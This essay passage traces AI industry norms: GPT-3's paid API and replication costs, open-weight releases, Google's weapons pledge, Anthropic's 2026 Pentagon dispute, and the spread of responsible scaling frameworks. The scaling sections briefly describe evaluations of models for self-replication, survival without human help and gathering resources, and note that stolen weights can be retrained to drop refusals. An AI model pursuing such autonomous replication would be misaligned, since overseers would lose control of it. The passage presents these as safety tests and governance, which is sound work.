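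### GPT-3 and the paid interface

OpenAI handled its next model, GPT-3, differently. The model, described in a May 2020 paper, had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI kept the weights private and in June began offering access through an application programming interface (API), its first commercial product. This let it vet developers and monitor how they used GPT-3. Shevlane (2022) argues in *Structured Access* that such arrangements can keep dangerous abilities out of general circulation while still letting people use the safe ones. API access also partly answers the academics' complaint, since researchers can test a model without having a copy.

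One OpenAI employee described the API to Shevlane as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2". A colleague said that researchers had first built the interface so that other staff could experiment with GPT-3, and that people then realised it might be good enough to sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, and the colleague acknowledged "a slight incentive to try and make some money".

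Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) examines what happened next by comparing nine models, including GPT-3. For each model, Cottier estimated when the developer produced it, how much computing and how many people it took, and how widely the developer shared it. The first successful replication of GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, in May 2022. Replicating GPT-3 took far longer and cost far more than replicating GPT-2.

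| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| First replica of full size with shared weights | Brown University students | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Time after OpenAI's publication | 6 months | 23 months |
| Computing for the final training run | about $50,000 | about $1.7 million |
| Computing including trial and error | about $500,000 | about $6 million |

Cottier concludes that the main obstacle to copying GPT-3 was the price of computing, followed by a shortage of people who could train such large models. So GPT-3 stayed closed nearly four times as long as GPT-2 at least partly because it was harder to copy, which has nothing to do with norms.

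Cost cannot explain everything, because several developers already had comparable models. Cottier identified nine from before OPT, and none of them had widely available weights. A successful norm would produce this pattern, but so would each company noticing that it could charge for access.

### A norm or a business model?

How each company made money is a fair guide to how openly it published its models. AI21, which had deferred to OpenAI out of respect in 2019, was selling access to its own large model by 2021 and did not publish the weights. Meta, which earned its money from advertising and had no such business to protect, went further towards openness than any other large American company.

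Other evidence is harder to explain by profit. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who worked on language models, has said that ethical concerns were the most important reason Google did not release them, and that Google was wary of putting them even into its own products. If Google had kept the weights only to make money from them, it would have been keener to use them. DeepMind had a model better than GPT-3 by December 2020 and, by Cottier's estimate, held back the paper for nine months. Cottier puts OpenAI's delay in publishing the GPT-3 paper at four months, though the OpenAI employee who described that delay to Shevlane said "it's months, it doesn't really count". Cottier believes both companies were partly trying to postpone wide access to a powerful model. Such delays earn nothing directly and risk losing credit to a rival, though they may also protect a technical lead.

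A company that earns more by keeping its model weights private than by publishing them gives up nothing by doing so, so a closed model doesn't prove restraint. Any restraint lies in turning away customers and blocking uses. OpenAI did some of this with GPT-3 and lost sales as a result. Profit may even have made companies withhold weights for longer, since they have kept their best models behind paid interfaces for years, while the unpaid delay over GPT-2 lasted months. But profit gives a company that gains from openness no reason to withhold its own weights.

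Selling access to GPT-3 also worked against caution by showing rivals why the model was worth copying, even though keeping the weights made it harder to copy. OpenAI's researchers had tried to keep GPT-3 quiet by burying its abilities in what one employee called "a really big, dull paper". Then the API's first customers began posting their results online, and by late July GPT-3 was famous. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that sped up the development of similar models.

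### The return of open weights

Withholding models also provoked others into publishing their own. Leahy, who had kept his GPT-2 replica private for the sake of a norm, later co-founded EleutherAI, as Improve the News' *Connor Leahy* records. The volunteer group set out to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, but it ran short of computing power and instead published a 20-billion-parameter model in February 2022. Leahy still worried about advanced AI, and considered OpenAI's demonstration of GPT-3 potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone had ever done. But EleutherAI wanted independent researchers to be able to study large models, including for safety. Meta gave a similar reason for releasing OPT, arguing that restricted access had made it harder to understand such models and correct their faults. Zellers had made much the same argument about GPT-2.

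Meta at first shared the largest version of OPT only with researchers it approved. Such partial openness proved hard to maintain. In 2022, Stability AI offered access to its image generator Stable Diffusion through its own servers before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Meta limited its next language model, LLaMA, to approved researchers in February 2023, but the weights were on public file-sharing networks about a week later. That July, Meta published Llama 2 for almost anyone, including businesses, to download and use.

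In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Meta and several Chinese developers had already published strong open-weight models, so OpenAI was no longer the first mover it had been with GPT-2. In 2019 it had released smaller versions first and watched what people did with them. This time it did not stagger the release by size, but postponed it for extra safety tests. As part of these, it trained a version for dangerous biological and hacking tasks to see how much an attacker could get out of it. OpenAI published the models after concluding that even this version fell short of the capability threshold in its safety framework.

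Staged release lasted better when developers kept the weights to themselves. They could give a new model to a few users first and widen access later, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, without relying on hundreds of outsiders to keep the weights private. It's unclear how much of this OpenAI's example caused. Software companies had long tested products on small groups of users, and paid interfaces made it easy to do the same with AI. OpenAI most clearly influenced the few groups that said in 2019 that they were waiting for it, and that wait had ended by November.

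## Did Google's refusal to build AI for weapons bind its rivals, or Google itself?

A developer that declines military work turns away a paying customer, who can hire a rival instead. OpenAI had no buyer waiting when it withheld GPT-2. Google declined some military work in 2018, and Anthropic did so in 2026. Other companies took their place both times, although in 2026 OpenAI also accepted part of the limit Anthropic had insisted on.

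### Project Maven and the 2018 pledge

Google was a contractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse video from surveillance drones. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes the analysis as part of the military's targeting work. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stop, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that dozens then resigned. Google gave in and said it would not renew the contract.

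About a week later, on June 7, 2018, Google published seven principles for its work on AI and listed four kinds of application it would not pursue. It ruled out weapons and anything else whose main purpose or use is to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out technologies that gather or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", technologies likely to do more harm than good, and technologies whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights.

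Google said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue, and would look for more such work. The wording of its pledge was also open to interpretation. A general-purpose model doesn't have injury as its principal purpose, even if an army uses it to pick targets. Maven was a borderline case, because software that labels objects in drone footage injures nobody but may help someone else injure people. Google said that in judging harmful uses it would consider whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or building a custom one, a distinction that became important eight years later.

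Google called the principles the right foundation for its own company and for the future development of AI, but added that there was "room for many voices in this conversation". It did not press rivals to follow its example, whereas OpenAI did with GPT-2 the next year.

### Rivals that wanted the work

Palantir, which builds data-analysis software for governments, took over Maven. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* values Google's contract at a few million dollars and Palantir's later investment in Maven at $13 billion.

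Microsoft and Amazon publicly took the opposite position from Google. In October 2018 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company would keep selling technology to the US military, though employees who objected could ask to move to other projects. That month Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, said the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department. Both companies were competing for JEDI, a military cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion.

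Google dropped out of the JEDI competition, also in October, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. This is the clearest sign that the pledge led Google to forgo business after Maven. But Google also said it lacked some of the required certifications, so it may have given up a contract it was unlikely to win.

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest looking at how people justify breaking a norm. Smith and Bezos felt a need to explain themselves, but they presented military work as a duty, not as an exception to a rule they otherwise accepted. This suggests that they were responding to a controversy more than to a norm.

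In December 2022 Google won a share of the Pentagon's next big cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion. Google's pledge, which covered weapons and some surveillance, did not forbid taking the contract.

### How the bans fell away

OpenAI's usage policies once prohibited all "military and warfare" uses, a broader ban than Google's. It is unknown whether Google's example influenced this policy, and OpenAI gave up little by it while it had no defence business. In January 2024 OpenAI removed the phrase but kept a ban on using its services to develop or use weapons. It said that some national-security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

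Other companies also moved towards military and intelligence work later that year. In November Meta exempted US agencies and their contractors from its ban on military use of its Llama models. The same month Anthropic arranged with Palantir and Amazon to supply Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies. In December OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons company, on defences against drones.

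In February 2025 Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", as The Next Web reports. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI. In its revised principles, Google still promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but no longer ruled out building AI for weapons.

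Google dropped the pledge after more than six and a half years. By then OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all opened their models to defence work, so Google, the first mover, was following its rivals. It may have been thinking more of China than of these American companies, since the reason it gave was competition between countries. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

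### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic was eager to supply the military before it became reluctant. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company had been the first frontier developer to put models on the US government's classified networks. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human.

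*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the dispute developed. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract.

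Amodei defended the two limits on different grounds. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence but that today's models are too unreliable to run them, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve them. He objected to mass surveillance on principle. He pointed out that the government can lawfully buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble these into a full picture of anyone's life. A contract that allowed every lawful use would therefore allow some of the surveillance he wanted to rule out.

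On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. He told the company that its concerns were understandable, but that he had many other vendors who had never raised them.

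Anthropic refused, and few developers have faced such visible consequences for a restraint. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation in March was narrower. According to *A statement from Dario Amodei*, it applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Even so, Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

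### The government's case

The government's main argument is that elected officials and the military, not suppliers, should decide how to use a weapon or tool within the law. Common Dreams quotes Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, as saying it would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". He also denied that the Pentagon wanted the disputed uses. In Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, he calls mass surveillance of Americans illegal and says the Pentagon does not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

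The Pentagon may have had reason to reject contractual limits even on uses it didn't want, because someone has to interpret a contract, and words like "mass" and "autonomous" are hard to apply in a war. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said that in December 2025 its leaders suggested the military could call them in real time to ask for an exception. No commander would want to depend on that. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank whose views are close to the administration's, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but argues that a supplier of critical systems creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses.

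These are good reasons to choose another supplier, but it is less clear that they justify treating Anthropic as a possible saboteur. Michael warned in his memorandum that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the district court's order, found that Anthropic had no access that would let it do this once it had delivered a model. She also noted that Michael emailed Amodei about the contract the day after the formal designation, writing, "I think we are very close here." In August 2026 she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

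In September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one for the government. The rulings can both stand because the Pentagon had made two designations under different laws, and each court considered a different one. The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that even without sabotage the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Lin had thought a similar point applied equally to every developer's models.

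On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely. Meanwhile, the designation that the court upheld keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

### What the other companies signed

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day the government cut off Anthropic. Sam Altman said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. The Intercept (2026) wrote that readers should not expect proof.

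OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes contract terms that let the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes", but not to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This restriction adds little to existing rules unless the government later relaxes them, in which case it would matter because OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the versions in force at signing.

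The original surveillance clause was also tied to existing law, and within days Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that OpenAI's description of it appeared misleading. On March 2 OpenAI announced an addition under which the Pentagon would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by buying personal data about them. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the models.

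This addition covers the gap in the law that Amodei had described four days earlier, and its wording is binding. However, the bans on "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking may not cover a system that targets foreigners but incidentally collects information on Americans. The clause also opens with a statement that it is consistent with applicable laws, which a government lawyer might read as a limit on it.

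OpenAI also relies on technical controls, which may make its arrangement stronger than Anthropic's was. It runs the models in the cloud with its own safeguards, including automated filters, and involves employees with security clearances. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude and could enforce its limits only through the contract. OpenAI argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because such weapons would need a copy of the model on the device itself. This protection is probably incomplete, because a model in a data centre could presumably still choose targets and send them to a weapon.

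Google agreed in April to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, the system is not meant for, and "should not be used for", domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, added that Google must remove technical safeguards that interfere with lawful uses.

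| | Anthropic's proposed terms | OpenAI's contract | Google's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic mass surveillance | Prohibited | Intentional surveillance prohibited, including with purchased data | "Should not be used for" |
| Autonomous weapons | Prohibited | Prohibited where law or policy already requires human control | "Should not be used for" without appropriate human oversight |
| Developer's technical control | None after delivery | Runs its own safeguards | Must adjust safeguards when the government asks |

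xAI accepted "all lawful use" too, and Nolan reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to similar terms. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements covering classified networks with eight companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The Washington Times (2026) gives the agreed purpose as "lawful operational use". Outsiders can't tell what further limits these agreements contain. In July the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) complained that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about them.

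### Which rivals followed, and why

Google's 2018 pledge fails the first of the five tests. Within months, the rivals that mattered most for military work said they would not do the same, and OpenAI's early ban has no known connection to the pledge, so the questions about cause and content hardly apply. The pledge did shape Google's own conduct for some years, though it was vague enough to allow most military work.

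Anthropic's refusal had more influence, almost all of it on OpenAI. OpenAI claimed the same two limits and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit systems. In its announcement, OpenAI answered Amodei's statement point by point, so Anthropic clearly affected at least how OpenAI described its contract. OpenAI also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk, and asked it to offer every developer the same terms. However, OpenAI says it had already stayed out of classified work because its safeguards weren't ready, so it may have wanted some limits anyway.

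OpenAI also gained from the dispute, winning a contract on the day its competitor lost one. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. No public evidence shows that OpenAI's limits have lost it any business. They would become costly if the Pentagon wanted a lawful use that OpenAI's filters blocked, and the contract's promise to allow all lawful purposes could then conflict with OpenAI's control of its safeguards.

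The other developers' decision to sign is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks. All of them faced the same demand from the same customer, and after February they knew what the government might do to a company that refused. Nolan observes that Google could defend its deal by pointing out that others had accepted the same terms, and that refusing could bring serious legal and business risks. Anthropic's stand may have made Google more willing to sign, because it showed the consequences of refusing, while OpenAI and xAI showed that no other developer was holding out.

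In Granovetter's terms, a punishment like this raises the threshold of every undecided company. A developer that would have refused if one other did might now wait for three or four. Yet the Pentagon's bargaining position depended on having other vendors, as Hegseth told Anthropic. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had also refused, he could not have replaced Claude with a comparable American model. He might then have tried to use the Defense Production Act against all of them, so even a united refusal might have failed.

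### The part that staff played

Google gave up Maven under pressure from its employees, not because of a rival's example. It helped that the contract was small and that Google needed engineers who could easily find work elsewhere. In October 2018, Microsoft employees published an open letter asking their company not to bid for the much larger JEDI contract, but it bid anyway.

By 2026 Google's staff had lost much of their leverage. More than 580 of them, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter urging chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work. The Next Web dates the letter to April 27. Google signed its deal at 4 p.m. that day, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), and confirmed it on April 28. The letter later gathered about a thousand signatures,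 a quarter of the 2018 total, and Google kept the contract.

Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, attributes the change to layoffs, which have made technology workers less secure, and to companies' hopes of replacing some of them with AI. She says Google also learned from Maven and shut down many of the internal mailing lists and the social network that employees had used to organise. One researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, said many colleagues did not know about the new deal.

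The government's demand is a competing explanation. Maven was worth a few million dollars to Google, and the government did not punish the company for dropping it. In 2026 a refusal might have endangered all of Google's federal business, and even the employees who opposed Maven in 2018 might not have prevailed against that threat.

Pressure from employees seems to have worked better at OpenAI. Its deal led to dissent among staff, a customer boycott of ChatGPT and the resignation of at least one senior employee. Altman apologised for what he called a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. The stronger surveillance clause came three days after the first announcement. Google's deal, two months later, attracted less attention and has weaker wording. A comparison of two companies is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that OpenAI's limits owed more to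 pressure from its staff and customers than to any wish to match Anthropic.

Anthropic may have helped to create that pressure. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Its refusal had given them two specific limits to ask for, and an example of a company that had accepted large losses to keep them. This resembles the effect on staff that Amodei describes in his account of the race to the top, though at Google the effect was too weak to change the contract.

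Google still showed some restraint after dropping the pledge. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice controls for swarms of autonomous drones, although it had advanced in the contest. Google told the government it lacked the resources, but records that Bloomberg reviewed, described by The Next Web, show that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google was willing to sell the military a general-purpose model but not to build a system for commanding drones, a distinction much like the one its 2018 principles had allowed. Because Google did not announce the ethical reason, rivals had no public example to follow.

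## How did Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy spread to other companies?

Google's weapons pledge and Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms both sent business to rivals. The Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on September 19, 2023, did not require Anthropic to turn away customers at first, because its stricter rules applied to models that did not exist yet. That made it easy to imitate, and by early 2026 eleven other companies had published similar frameworks. It is hard to tell how many of them did so because of Anthropic, since a nonprofit and several governments were asking for much the same thing at the time.

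### How the policy worked

The policy covered catastrophes, which Anthropic defined as large-scale devastation directly caused by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the American laboratory safety levels for handling dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for plainly harmless systems, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for the models of the time, including Anthropic's own Claude 2, which could sometimes give information about biological weapons that a search engine couldn't, but too unreliably to be useful. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tests for the ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic did not define ASL-4, but promised to do so before it trained an ASL-3 model.

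A capability threshold separates each level from the next. Anthropic attached if-then commitments to each threshold. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it continues.

For biological weapons, the process started during training. Anthropic promised to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without recent improvements in technique. Anthropic also promised to test every three months, to catch improvements made after the main training. It aimed to have the tests trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model just missed triggering one test, the next would come at four times the compute, before the model became dangerous at six times.

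If a model reached a test's threshold, Anthropic had to stop training unless it could already protect the model's weights well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them and a foreign state could not do so without significant expense. Theft mattered because a thief could cheaply retrain a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. For the same reason, Anthropic counted a model as ASL-3 if someone could bring out the dangerous ability for less than 1 percent of the cost of training it, even if the finished product refused such requests.

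Anthropic then had to meet further conditions before anyone, including its own staff, used the model. Leading experts had to spend at least many dozens of hours on each type of threat and fail to get seriously useful help from the model. Automated filters had to check for misuse, and Anthropic or the customer had to keep records of use for at least 30 days. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to hold the model back, and it said it would manage its finances so that it could afford such a pause.

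Anthropic also tried to prevent its rivals' behaviour from lowering its own standards. It measured how much danger a model added beyond search engines and textbooks, and ruled out comparison with other companies' models so that it could not use a rival's reckless release to justify its own. It made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

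### From one framework to twelve

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Leading AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House |
| September 19, 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect |
| September 26, 2023 | ARC Evals, later METR, publishes the general idea |
| October 26, 2023 | OpenAI announces a Preparedness team and a forthcoming policy |
| October 27, 2023 | The UK publishes safety policies it had requested from companies |
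| December 18, 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and sixteen companies sign commitments at the AI summit in Seoul |
| February 2025 | AI summit in Paris, the deadline for signatories' frameworks |
| March 2025 | METR counts twelve published frameworks |
| Early 2026 | GovAI counts Anthropic and eleven others |

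OpenAI was the first to follow Anthropic, publishing its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) thirteen weeks later. OpenAI graded models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. It would release a model only if every grade was medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing one only if every grade was high or lower.

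Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. It set "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which a model might pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation.

In Seoul that month, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. More than a year after the idea appeared, *The current state of RSPs* still listed only Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind as having something like a responsible scaling policy, and noted that several others had promised to publish theirs by February.

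Most of the other policies came out around the deadline. The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also listed Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, the coding startup Magic, Canada's Cohere, South Korea's Naver and Abu Dhabi's G42. The December update listed the same twelve companies.

### Signs of Anthropic's influence

OpenAI clearly knew about Anthropic's policy when it wrote its own. It credited other organisations with "publishing Responsible Scaling Policies" and encouraged the industry to adopt similar approaches. At that point Anthropic was the only frontier developer with such a policy. In its update for the British AI summit, OpenAI (2023) also compared its policy with Anthropic's by explaining why it did not use the same name. It said that a model can become much more capable through better methods, without an increase in scale. OpenAI may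 have added this explanation later, since it was still using another title for its planned policy when the update first appeared.

The two policies are also similar in detail. Both treat "hundreds of billions of dollars" of damage as catastrophic, and both require stronger safeguards based on what a model can do rather than its size or intended use. This structure became common; in December 2025 METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

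Outsiders have also credited Anthropic. GovAI writes that many companies modelled their frameworks on the RSP, though it does not say which companies or how it knows. Anthropic, which has an interest in being seen as the leader, called the policy a "first-of-its-kind public commitment" in a 2025 version. The policy did come first, but that doesn't show that other companies would have done nothing without it.

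### An idea with several sponsors

Anthropic did not invent the responsible scaling policy. It described its policy as "in the spirit of" a framework that the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. ARC Evals was then part of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later became METR.

A week after Anthropic's policy took effect, ARC Evals published a general framework for such policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a post now credited to METR. A good policy, under this framework, has five parts. The developer states which dangerous abilities would be too much for its current protections, what those protections are, how it will test for the abilities, what it will do if they appear before its protections are adequate (including pausing), and how outsiders can check that it follows the policy. ARC Evals also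 proposed letting a developer continue scaling if rivals' progress became unacceptably dangerous and nothing else had worked, provided that it told its staff, its board and the authorities that scaling was no longer safe.

ARC Evals said it had been consulting several parties and thought it realistic to hope that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, which is roughly what happened. ARC Evals also had a working relationship with OpenAI, because the Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 before release to see whether it could copy itself and gather resources. OpenAI could therefore have learned of the idea from ARC Evals rather than from Anthropic.

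Governments also pushed companies toward such policies. In the White House commitments of July 2023, companies had already agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities and protect the models' weights. OpenAI presented its framework as one more way of meeting those commitments, and Anthropic acknowledged that its ASL-2 safeguards largely overlapped with them.

That September the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading companies to set out their safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park in November. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists nine areas the request covered, beginning with "responsible capability scaling", and seven companies that answered. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* describes such scaling in terms very close to the RSP. Companies would say in advance which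 risks they would monitor, whom they would notify, and at what level of danger they would slow down or pause.

Even Anthropic gave the British government some credit. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its answer to the request, the company welcomed the government's advocacy, agreed that such a protocol was key, and wrote that "This motivated the publication" of its policy. "This" could mean the advocacy or Anthropic's own belief that the protocol was key, and a company has reason to be polite when a government asks about its safety practices. Still, Anthropic may have been responding to some of the same pressure as its rivals.

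OpenAI had also been doing its own related work. OpenAI and Microsoft ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve the release of models above a certain capability and had already reviewed GPT-4. OpenAI later said the board had some features of a responsible scaling policy, although the board did not decide whether to train a model.

OpenAI's October announcement is weaker evidence of independence. In *Frontier risk and preparedness*, OpenAI promised a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", evidently the document it published in December under another name. The promise came five weeks after Anthropic published its policy. That was enough time for OpenAI to react to Anthropic, but OpenAI could also plausibly have been finishing something it had begun in the summer.

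### What separates the explanations

If rivals were copying Anthropic, their frameworks should contain things that only Anthropic had written. If the rivals were all working from METR's idea, their frameworks should share its general components and differ in the rest.

Most of the evidence on wording fits the second pattern. OpenAI graded each danger separately instead of adopting numbered safety levels for whole models. The grades that decided whether it could release a model took its safeguards into account, while Anthropic deliberately left safeguards out of its threshold. In October 2023 OpenAI listed "autonomous replication and adaptation", ARC Evals' name for the problem, among the risks it would track. Aleksander Madry, who led the Preparedness team, explained OpenAI's framework in a talk nine days before it appeared, *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (Madry, 2023). He gave OpenAI's own reasons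 for it and mentioned neither Anthropic nor responsible scaling. The framework did acknowledge such policies, but linked to ARC Evals' post. In the later *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it draws on the proposal "first introduced by METR", along with industry best practices.

Later companies seem to have borrowed from whichever framework suited them. Microsoft grades dangers as low, medium, high or critical, as OpenAI does. Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds" closely resembles DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". Magic's policy is the closest to Anthropic's. One of its sentences begins "Our current understanding suggests at least four threat models", and a sentence in the RSP starts with the same first six words.

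Anthropic may have borrowed from OpenAI as well. Anthropic's first policy described its weapons threshold in general terms, as a substantial increase in risk. In December 2023 OpenAI defined its threshold as helping people with basic training, such as an introductory biology course. By 2025 Anthropic defined its own as helping people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. Shared advisers could also explain the similarity, since both companies consulted experts in a small field.

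The timing of publication is better evidence of why the later adopters acted than of why OpenAI did. A company following Anthropic's example could have published at any time, while one responding to governments would have published when governments expected it to. METR had three frameworks to study in August 2024. Seven months later, just after the Paris deadline, there were twelve, and the number stayed the same for the rest of the year. This looks more like a response to a deadline than like Finnemore and Sikkink's norm cascade.

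The list of adopters also suggests that the Seoul summit had an influence, since all twelve companies were among the twenty that signed its commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes all twelve frameworks as following the summit, although Anthropic's and OpenAI's are older. This does not prove that the summit caused them, because a company already planning a framework had little to lose by signing. According to METR's undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories had published no such framework: Mistral, Inflection, Zhipu, Minimax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Excluding the three companies that moved early, nine of the remaining seventeen signatories kept their promise to publish.

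For these nine, the commitment to governments is the more likely immediate cause. Anthropic could still have contributed, because governments can more easily ask for a kind of document that already exists. When the British government endorsed responsible capability scaling in October 2023, it noted that several companies were already practising it. By the time of the Seoul summit, it could cite published frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

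OpenAI would probably have written a similar policy eventually, because it had the White House commitments, the Deployment Safety Board and its contacts with ARC Evals. Anthropic's policy may have led it to publish sooner, or to include firmer rules about when to stop. But no OpenAI employee has publicly cited Anthropic as the reason, whereas staff at Hugging Face and AI21 did cite OpenAI in 2019. The evidence that Anthropic set this norm is therefore weaker than the evidence that OpenAI set one with GPT-2, even though far more companies followed and their frameworks have lasted longer.

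### What became law

Lawmakers took an early interest in responsible scaling. ARC Evals' September 2023 proposal cited a California state senator's press release that already discussed it. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules on AI.

SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, "implement" them and "comply with" them. Developers must describe, among other things, how they set and assess the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with this law and with the EU's code. The framework covers harms of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below the thousands of deaths in Anthropic's first policy. It also provides for reports on new models and serious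 safety incidents, a yearly reassessment, and publication of major changes and the reasons for them within 30 days. According to GovAI, SB 53 also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which also requires a published framework, gives large developers 72 hours to report a serious incident to the state.

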